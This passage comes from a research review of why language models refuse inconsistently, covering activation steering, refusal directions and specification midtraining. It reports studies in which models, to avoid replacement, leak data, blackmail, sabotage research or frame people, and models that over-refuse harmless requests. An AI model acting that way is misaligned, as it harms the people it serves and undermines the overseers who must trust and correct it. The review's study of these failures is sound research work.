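Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the model's hidden states for these requests with two reference clusters, one from harmful requests it refused and one from harmless requests it answered, to see which was closer. They did this at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that closes the user's turn.

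| Where the researchers looked | Harmless requests that the model refused | Harmful requests that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | closer to the harmless cluster | closer to the harmful cluster |
| End of the prompt | closer to the harmful, refused cluster | closer to the harmless, answered cluster |

Activations thus tended to group by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request and, a few tokens later at the end of the prompt, by whether the model would refuse. When the model refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request usually still grouped with those for other harmless requests, as the rival account predicts.

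The researchers computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from differences of means at the two positions. The cosine similarity of these directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't distinguish their effects. The researchers therefore designed a test in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for opposite words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

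Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal direction doesn't reverse the model's judgment of harm. That goes somewhat beyond what their test shows, because "No" is also a word used to refuse. In their example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", although the request was as harmful as before. The direction may simply promote refusing words whatever the question. If so, an unchanged "No" about a cake is weak evidence about the underlying judgment. The effect of the harmfulness direction is more informative, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal.

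The causal claim has not held up in every model, however. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23 percent from Llama 3.1 8B. When he matched the strength of the steering and added a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed none of Llama's answers, so only the Qwen result supports the causal claim.

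The two signals also look more separate in some layers than in others. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a direction for each signal in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in layers 20 to 28. The researchers then fine-tuned models so that harmful requests scored high on both directions and harmless requests on neither. The tuned models fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the originals and refused fewer harmless ones. This would be expected if a loose link between the signals caused both errors, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for part of the gain.

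*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides further support by comparing 18 pairs of models, each made up of a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers tested how well each part's output distinguished harmful from harmless requests. They also measured how much each part raised the scores of words that typically open a refusal, relative to words that open an answer, and how much larger that increase was for harmful requests.

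Harm was already readable before assistant training, and the training did not systematically make it more readable. But the MLPs' contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs, and the median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the network rose from 23 percent to 64 percent. In these models, then, assistant training mostly built the link from detecting harm to refusing.

### Understanding a request and refusing it

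Researchers can also test the rival account without looking at activations, by asking a model about the harm in a request and separately recording whether it refuses. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests egocentric assistants this way. These assistants see through a camera the user wears, for example in smart glasses. The benchmark pairs 2,902 harmful requests with first-person video clips of 3 to 10 seconds.

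To measure understanding, they asked each model what the user intended to do, whether that could cause harm and, if so, to whom, how and with what result. GPT-4.1 compared the replies with reference answers. A request counted as understood if the model correctly identified the intended action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for its description of the harm, the cutoff that agreed best with human reviewers. Any reply that withheld usable help for safety reasons counted as a refusal.

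Across nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2 percent for requests that the model understood and 24.4 percent for the others. The models refused more often when they understood the request, but they helped with about half of the requests whose harm they could describe. The table gives rates calculated from the benchmark's results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Requests understood | Refusal rate when understood | Refusal rate when not understood | Share of unsafe answers given despite understanding |
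|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 83% | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 71% | 50% | 25% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 63% | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47% | 30% | 18% | 43% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 20% | 36% | 33% | 19% |

Muse Spark raises the pooled figures considerably because it both understood and refused far more than the other models. Without it, they drop to about 40 and 23 percent. The last column, which is more relevant to the dispute, shows that in all seven open models, most unsafe answers went to requests whose harm the model had failed to identify, which is a failure of detection. In the two closed models, which understood much more, most unsafe answers went to requests whose harm the model had identified. The rival account may therefore fit stronger models better, though two models are limited evidence. The benchmark provides no evidence about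 false refusals because all its requests are harmful.

A model that recognizes harm when asked about it may not make that judgment while it works. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. When asked whether to proceed, agents that reasoned in writing before answering said to stop on 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of matched harmless ones, but they still went on to carry out harmful tasks. When asked at the final confirmation, agents said to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks if the fact that revealed the harm was on the current screen, but in only 2 to 14 percent if they had read it several screens earlier. Some apparent failures to act on knowledge are therefore failures to apply it at the right time.

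The gap also varies by subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted how often open models correctly identified a harm and gave guidance anyway. The rate was 4 percent for trafficking, 39 percent for labor abuses and 79 percent for surveillance. This pattern could come from a threshold that varies by topic or from a rule that treats the topics differently. Many developers' rules are probably more permissive about designing a surveillance system than about trafficking.

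### The same requests with tools present

A cleaner comparison keeps the request fixed and changes only the setting. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in conversation and in settings with tools, which are software functions a model can call to take an action. They showed the models the relevant tools and told them to reply in ordinary prose in one condition and to use the tools in another. The table shows refusal rates for the two models whose rates fell most and the two whose rates fell least.

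| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, reply in prose | Instructed to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less often once tools were visible. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools had little consistent effect.

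The models still had the information about harm. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction from the conversations and applied it to the prompts that included tools. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

They then compared refusal at equal scores on the harm direction. In conversation, models refused most harmful requests even when the score was low. With tools, they began to refuse only at a considerably higher score. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, the two refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. In the threshold rule, θ rose while *h* stayed readable. A list of tools is a surface cue because it doesn't make a request less harmful, but here it seems to act mainly on the threshold.

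Two features of the study weaken the comparison. The harm directions from the two settings were only partly similar (cosine similarity 0.22 to 0.71), so equal scores may not mean equal estimates of harm. The study also used a language model to judge conversational replies but counted tool calls in the other setting, and this difference could account for some of the gap.

### Whether the harm signal is itself a cue

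All the evidence from activations depends on the assumption that a direction or probe that separates harmful from harmless requests detects harm. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, and like any classifier, it can learn shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that classified over 98 percent of familiar requests correctly. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored 84 to 100 percent on the same data. On two unfamiliar datasets, the probes detected 0 to 43 percent of harmful requests.

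Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, one became a request about how to make bread. The probes labeled only 8 to 37 percent of these harmless requests as benign. After GPT-4o reworded them to change their form, the probes labeled 83 to 100 percent as benign. The probes had evidently learned sentence form. They had also learned vocabulary, since they flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe XSTest questions as malicious.

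This is a serious problem for claims based on probes alone. The same doubt applies to Zhao's clusters, because wrongly refused harmless requests might resemble other harmless requests in form. But models may still have a better signal of harm, since the probes only had to tell harmful questions from ordinary instructions, and surface cues were enough for that.

An exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, helps separate the two possibilities. They computed harm directions at 39 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B. Even in a nearly untrained network, the directions reached an AUROC of about 0.9, but this fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the test requests were rewritten in different vocabulary. In the fully trained model, the score on the rewritten requests was high again. Word cues can therefore produce a high score in a network that can't understand anything,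 but the trained model also has a signal that still works when the vocabulary changes.

Weng and colleagues found that the safe XSTest questions that models refused had higher harm scores than those they answered, although lower than plainly harmful requests. Under the simplest version of the rival account, both groups of safe questions should have scored about the same. Alarming words or topics apparently raised *h*, so at least some false refusals begin with an error in detecting harm.

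A signal that can be read from a model's activations may also play no part in its decision. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo 3 by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and measuring how much of the full swap's effect each part reproduced. Swapping a broad set of directions that carry moral content reproduced 66 percent of the effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals seem to draw on little of the moral information that its judgments use, although 42 pairs were too few to establish the difference between judgment and refusal statistically. In Llama 3.1 8B, the broad set reproduced similar shares of both effects, 79 percent for judgments and 85 percent for refusal, so not all models show this gap.

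Steering experiments answer only part of the objection. They show that a model responds when researchers push its activations along a direction, perhaps further than any real request would. But the direction might represent alarming words rather than harm, and if the model refuses because of such words, pushing along that direction would also produce refusals. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the direction with one built from single words, and test requests that vary harm and wording independently.

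## The view that examples of correct behavior leave the rule open

A model could detect harm accurately, act on it every time, and still refuse the wrong requests because it had learned a different rule from the one the developer wrote. Any finite set of correct decisions fits many rules, a problem usually called underdetermination, so a model that learns only from decisions may adopt an unintended rule without making an error in training. People who hold this view generally propose teaching the model the text of the rule and the reasons for it, as well as examples.

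### Many rules fit the same decisions

Suppose again that the developer's rule is to refuse help with injuring people and answer everything else. The table compares this rule with two invented alternatives.

| Request | Refuse help with injuring people | Refuse help with crimes | Refuse anything about violence against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In training* | | | |
| Planning an assault | refuse | refuse | refuse |
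| Stopping a Python process | answer | answer | answer |
| Making soup | answer | answer | answer |
| *New* | | | |
| Dodging a train fare | answer | refuse | answer |
| Explaining a historical assassination | answer | answer | refuse |
| Talking a friend into a diet that would damage their health | refuse | answer | answer |

All three rules give the correct decision on every training request, including the Python request that a keyword rule gets wrong. On the new requests, each rival rule leads to one false refusal and one harmful compliance.

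Adding the train fare to the training set would eliminate the second rule, but many others would remain. If there are *N* kinds of prompt and the training set covers *n* of them, then 2^(*N* − *n*) rules fit the set perfectly. If 20 yes-or-no properties describe a prompt, *N* is 1,048,576, and a training set that covers 1,000 kinds leaves 2^1,047,576 rules. Covering one more kind halves the number of rules, which reaches one only when the set covers every kind.

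Most of these rules are absurd, and no model would learn them. The count shows only that the data don't determine which of the fitting rules a model learns, so this must depend on something else, such as what the model learned in pretraining or how easily it can extract each feature. Surface cues are a special case, in which the unintended rule refers to words, topics or sentence forms. In the earlier example, training on the 50 prompts that contradicted the keyword rule at least pushed the model away from it. When an unintended rule fits every example, no prompt has this effect, so more training on the same data wouldn't correct it.

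Underdetermination doesn't by itself explain why rewording a request would change the decision. Both rival rules in the table depend on what a request means, so a model that followed either one would make the same decision however the request was worded. It would still violate behavioral consistency, for instance by refusing the train fare and answering the soup question when the developer's rule permits both. Rewording changes the decision only if the learned rule depends partly on wording. Such rules also fit a training set that contains one wording of each request, but underdetermination is no reason to expect them more than other rules that fit.

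One objection is that any set of examples fits more than one rule, yet language models often generalize well. The argument therefore needs evidence that the same examples can lead a model to learn different rules in practice.

### Identical examples, different values

Li and colleagues provide such evidence with a method they call model spec midtraining. After pretraining, but before any fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, they train a model on varied synthetic documents that discuss its specification. The documents resemble ordinary pretraining text rather than conversations and cover both what the model should do and why.

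Their demonstration uses fine-tuning chats in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a general value of affordability, a preference for things associated with America, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data.

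The two models generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper and more accessible items in areas that the cheese data didn't cover, including art, transportation and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

To check whether the documents alone had taught the two values, the researchers gave other models the documents and general instruction training but no cheese preferences. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the cheese data evidently strengthened whichever value the documents had connected with the cheese preferences.

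Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the same effect in a larger model and a more rule-like task. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had recently, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest.

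On new assignments where the charter and profit conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. However, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model behaved the same whatever documents it had read. In both experiments, the researchers made the examples ambiguous on purpose, so the results show that documents can settle a choice that examples leave open, but not how much real refusal data leaves open.

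### Misconduct by agents

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a problem closer to safety. A model works as a company's email agent, and the messages it reads show that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no situations like this one.

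As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant writes out its reasoning before it answers. This copies the supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment without the reinforcement learning that follows. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Model | Original model | Deliberative-alignment baseline | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
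| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining made a very large difference for the older model and a modest one for the newer model, where the baseline already removed most of the misconduct. On both models, midtraining still did better than the baseline when the fine-tuning that followed it had no written reasoning.

The gap also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Models midtrained on 41 million tokens of documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a given rate of misconduct. But as the number of examples approached 80,000, Qwen3's misconduct fell almost to zero with or without midtraining, provided that the examples included reasoning. Enough examples with reasoning apparently narrowed the choice of rule about as well as the documents did, at least on this test. The scaling results come from a single training run for each setting.

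Two details of the set-up affect how far these results generalize. The specification for this experiment discussed self-preservation at length, including why fear of termination can distort judgment, so the agent scenarios were very different from the fine-tuning conversations but close to the subject of the documents. According to a reply, apparently from the team, in the LessWrong discussion of the work by Li and colleagues, these tests also applied midtraining to models that had already learned to act as assistants. The cheese experiment followed the intended order, applying midtraining to base models before any fine-tuning.

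### Reasons compared with bare rules

Developers who teach a model the text must also decide what the text should contain. They can write explicit rules, or they can explain values and rely on the model's judgment. Li and colleagues note that this choice explains some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. The argument for giving reasons is that a model can use a rule's purpose to decide what to do in situations the rule doesn't mention. In the invented example above, a reason such as "people should not come to physical harm" would exclude the rival rule about crimes. The argument for more rules is that values may be too vague to constrain behavior, while detailed rules cover more situations explicitly.

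To compare the two, the researchers wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated the rules with no explanation, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules. The second and third were the same length, and all three versions of the training data had the same number of tokens.

Reasons and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. They differed more in how often they prevented policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety policy to justify a harmful action.

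| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons clearly did better than subrules on Qwen2.5, but on Qwen3 there was little misuse left to remove. The figures come from reading the models' written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced an action. Policy misuse is still a good example of underdetermination, because a model that misuses a policy has learned its words but applied them to a purpose the developer didn't intend.

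In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared examples of correct actions with examples that also explained those actions, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios that gave it an incentive to do so. The model did one of these things in 22 percent of trials.

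The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these correct decisions lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new responses with an instruction encouraging the assistant to think about its ethical position, and deleted the instruction before training. The decisions were as correct as before, but more of the responses explained why the harmful option was wrong.

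| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The comparison between 15 and 3 percent is the most relevant to the argument. Both training sets contained the right decision in every transcript, so the decisions can't account for the difference. The number of examples is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

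The advice data were quite unlike the test. A user describes a dilemma in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice but does not face the dilemma or take any action. Yet 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modeled on the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior.

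The quality of the explanation seems to have mattered more than the subject. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers omitted the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, only slightly less often than before training. This fits the view that models need the reasons as well as the decisions. But rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

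Results from a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, again showed that a low error rate on familiar cases leaves open what a model has learned. Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test, and it almost stopped blackmailing people in that test. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

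### How much contrary evidence a taught rule survives

If documents only settle what the examples leave open, a few examples that favor another rule should weaken the documents' influence. Baines and colleagues tested this by replacing 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that contradicted the documents.

| Subject of the documents | Choices that matched the documents, ambiguous examples only | With 2% contrary examples |
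|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximizing profit | 92% | 46% |

This is a weakness of midtraining, as the researchers say, but it also follows from the underdetermination argument. After the replacement in the first row, choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples, while following the charter fits 8,028. The examples now distinguish the two rules, and fine-tuning favors the one that fits them all.

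Real training data contain mistakes, which is a practical problem for developers. The best grader that Mu and colleagues tested misjudged 6 percent of propositions about responses, compared with the 2 percent error rate in this experiment. All 164 contrary assignments in the experiment pointed toward the same alternative rule, so scattered grader errors would do less damage. Errors that follow a pattern, such as penalizing any answer that mentions weapons, would be more like those in the experiment.

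The model that had switched to profit could still discuss the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed the charter, so asking a model about its rules would not have revealed the change. This resembles the gap between recognizing harm and refusing, except that here the researchers know the cause.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the examples never demonstrate. They divided the charter into seven clauses and fine-tuned models on assignments that required only five. The models learned those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. In a second experiment, which used an invented version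 of Python, fine-tuning models on some of the language's rules made them follow the other rules less often than before.

These results limit the proposed remedy considerably, because teaching the text was meant to cover cases that no example shows. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* suggests something similar. Its researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desired traits and then on chats that displayed them, and they credit the chats with making the traits hold up in unfamiliar situations.

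Later training can also weaken what a model learned from documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. They still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In realistic conversations they differed on few tests, and on agent tasks their average scores were about the same.

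Kutasov and colleagues found more lasting effects. In one experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In another, the benefit of constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which supported what the documents had taught, while OpenAI's rewarded only success at reasoning tasks. OpenAI's documents also described fictional scenarios, not its specification, so the two results don't contradict each other.

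Anthropic has since given a more cautious general assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Underdetermination would explain this, but so would a model learning surface cues, which also fail outside the situations where they were learned.

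### From misconduct to refusals

Li et al. and Kutasov et al. both measured misconduct by agents in tempting situations. Neither study measured whether a model gives the same decision when someone rewords a request, so applying their results to the boundary between refusing and answering is an inference.

The inference has some basis, since refusal training also shows the model decisions and leaves it to find the rule behind them. But the tasks differ. In the agent scenarios, the model has to reject a harmful option that would serve its goals, and an explanation of why the option is wrong could directly help it do so. A refusal decision requires the model to recognize what a request asks for. Knowing why a rule exists doesn't guarantee that the model will see two wordings as the same request, and teaching the text can't resolve cases where the text is vague.

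One of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments is more directly about refusals. Almost all of Claude 4's training against harmful requests had used conversations without tools. The researchers added descriptions of tools to such conversations and made the system prompts more varied, but kept the users' harmful requests the same. Although the tools were never useful for the task, training on these conversations reduced misconduct in the agent scenarios faster than training on the plain ones. Examples without tools may have left open whether the rule still applied when tools were available. That could also explain why the open models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refused less often when tools were visible, although nobody has examined those models' training data.

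More direct evidence about refusals comes from deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 for its first reasoning models. The company reported that o1 refused both more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. It compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using XSTest to measure false refusals and StrongREJECT, a test with disguised harmful requests, to measure harmful compliance.

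A better-learned rule should reduce both errors. But OpenAI blamed the earlier failures on a lack of time to think as well as on learning from labeled examples alone. Deliberative alignment gave the model time to reason and also taught it the policy text, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from learning the text. Extra reasoning might have helped even a model that had never seen the policy. Wang, Qin and colleagues found in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that models trained to refuse became much safer on unfamiliar attacks when the researchers sampled several responses and kept the best, which suggests that such models often have the knowledge they need but use it unreliably.

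Detailed rules have also had mixed effects in weaker models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave long, explicit safety codes to open models, which reason less well than OpenAI's. Referring to the codes consistently made the models less helpful and only sometimes made them more harmless. Simple rules with example cases worked better, and a training method based on them reduced false refusals while making the models more resistant to attacks.

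## The view that the written rule is less definite than it looks

Some inconsistent behavior may come from the developer's document itself, which the explanations so far have assumed gives one clear decision in every case. If its rules conflict, or if it uses a word such as "harmful" without specifying what it covers, the people and models that apply it in training may decide similar cases differently, and the trained model would then learn their inconsistency.

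### Contradiction, vagueness and silence

Small changes to the rule about injury can leave a case unsettled. Suppose the developer adds a rule to answer every question about sport, and someone asks how to injure an opponent in a boxing match. The rule about injury requires a refusal and the rule about sport forbids one, so the text contradicts itself.

The original rule is vague about a request to improve a boxer's punch, because "help with injuring people" might or might not cover it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example from law, in which an ordinance bans vehicles from a park and it is unclear whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle".

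A text is silent on any case it doesn't cover. Suppose a rule requires models to refuse help with injuring people and to answer everything else. If the developer deletes the second instruction, models must still refuse to help injure people, but the rule no longer covers a request to forge a signature.

Earlier, R(*m*) stood for the single decision that the rule assigns to a situation *m*. If the written rule contradicts itself about *m*, it assigns two decisions. If it doesn't cover *m*, it assigns none, and if it is vague about *m*, readers disagree about which decision it assigns.

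None of these defects directly explains why rewording a request would change a model's decision, because if the written rule doesn't settle a request, it doesn't settle a rewording with the same meaning either. The effect would have to come through training. If graders split evenly on some kind of request, they reward refusals and answers about equally, and the model doesn't learn a firm decision. A slight difference in wording could then determine whether it refuses or answers.

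### Conflicts inside the Model Spec

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for contradictions in the text itself. Their tool, VeriSpec, uses a language model to audit a specification, and they applied it to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They extracted 405 rules, each with a precondition *P*, which describes when the rule applies, and a postcondition *Q*, which describes what the response must then do. Rules *i* and *j* are inconsistent if some possible situation *s* exists in which

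*P*ᵢ(*s*) and *P*ⱼ(*s*) both hold, but no response satisfies both *Q*ᵢ(*s*) and *Q*ⱼ(*s*),

even after a reader takes into account the examples and exceptions elsewhere in the document. The two rules must also have the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already lets higher-level rules override lower-level ones.

Checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so the researchers sorted related rules into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 searched each group five times. For each conflict it reported, it had to describe a concrete situation, argue that no response could satisfy both rules, and explain why the rest of the document did not resolve the conflict. The searches produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

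In one confirmed case, a user gives the model code containing a syntax error and asks it to add explanatory comments and return only the code. One rule prohibits changes the user didn't request, and under another, code meant to run should typically have no syntax errors. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. Even here, a reader could argue that "typically" allows an exception.

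Another of the five doesn't clearly meet the researchers' own definition. In it, a parent who has described putting a child at risk asks the model for reassurance. One rule permits polite reassurance but doesn't require it, and another forbids flattery, so a model can comply with both by withholding the reassurance.

The remaining cases concern omissions that the law requires a model to hide, condemnation of slavery in a fictional speech, and a false statement in a text that the model must translate without comment. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August version had just clarified how models should handle false premises. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

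The audit found only five conflicts among the 405 rules. None concerns whether to refuse a harmful request, although 93 of the rules deal with when to decline a request or how much of it to fulfill. The audit may have missed conflicts between rules in different groups or among three or more rules. It also did not check for vague rules or for cases the rules don't cover.

The researchers also asked Claude to report conflicts in the same groups without requiring the supporting arguments. It reported 221, but review confirmed only three. Exceptions, worked examples or the order of authority resolved most of the others. An apparent conflict between two principles is therefore weak evidence of a contradiction.

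### Disagreement between models

Zhang and colleagues had earlier searched for defects indirectly, by looking for requests that models handled differently. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one, the user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, so the model must choose between doing the task as asked and serving the interests of the business. The researchers also created versions in which the user clearly favored one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

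Twelve leading models of 2025 answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favoring it) and scored the answers. The measure of disagreement on a request *x* was

*D*(*x*) = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. In a set of about 300,000 varied requests, the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

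To connect this disagreement with the text of the Model Spec, the researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against it. Three judge models read the whole document and labeled each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The table counts an answer as flagged if at least two judges labeled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| | Random requests | Requests on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed |
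|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five answers flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five answers flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models try very different approaches and all of them fail, the written rule may leave no acceptable answer. But among requests with at least one failure, all five answers failed in about 5 percent of the random requests and about 6 percent of the high-disagreement ones. Most of the increase in the bottom row therefore matches a general increase in failures, which could mean only that the high-disagreement requests were harder.

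Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree because they were trained differently, and that a defect in the specification produces no disagreement if every model handles it the same way. Zhang and colleagues found a possible example of models handling a conflict the same way. OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay against vaccines, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues also accept, in their summary of the study, that they can't attribute the models' differences to the specification alone.

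### Disagreement between judges

The judges provide more direct evidence of vagueness, because all three were given the same text. Of the same 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent.

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement among several judges exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P* is the average agreement between pairs of judges, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if they flagged responses at random at their average rate. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs agreed on 67.5, 72.4 and 76.8 percent of responses, so *P* is about 0.72. The judges flagged 40 percent of responses on average, so *P*ₑ is 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.20 / 0.48, or about 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

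Differences in strictness account for only part of the disagreement. The published rates imply that Claude flagged but o3 passed about 23 percent of the responses, and o3 flagged but Claude passed about 10 percent. If Claude had simply been stricter, the second figure would have been close to zero.

In one case, the judges disagreed about a model's refusal to give a user a modern slang and emoji version of a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust. Gemini accepted the refusal, citing a passage that lets a model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude rejected it, citing a passage that lets a model transform text the user provides, even if the text is sensitive. In cases like this, an unclear document could lead to inconsistent refusals.

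*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreement about short rules adapted from an early version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the 56 rules, a panel of five models failed to reach a unanimous verdict on more than half of the conversations they judged.

The researchers then rewrote five other rules to see whether clearer text would reduce disagreement. They had the same judge model interpret each rule in twelve ways, such as narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict. One rule required every response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to a ban on promoting or condoning them lowered the average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

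This is good evidence that wording affects how much interpretations of a rule differ. A soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it is unclear whether the original rule allows it, while the revised rule plainly does. But the revised rule is clearer partly because it requires less. A response that says nothing against torture could break the original rule and satisfy the revised one, though most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

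### A developer's model as its own judge

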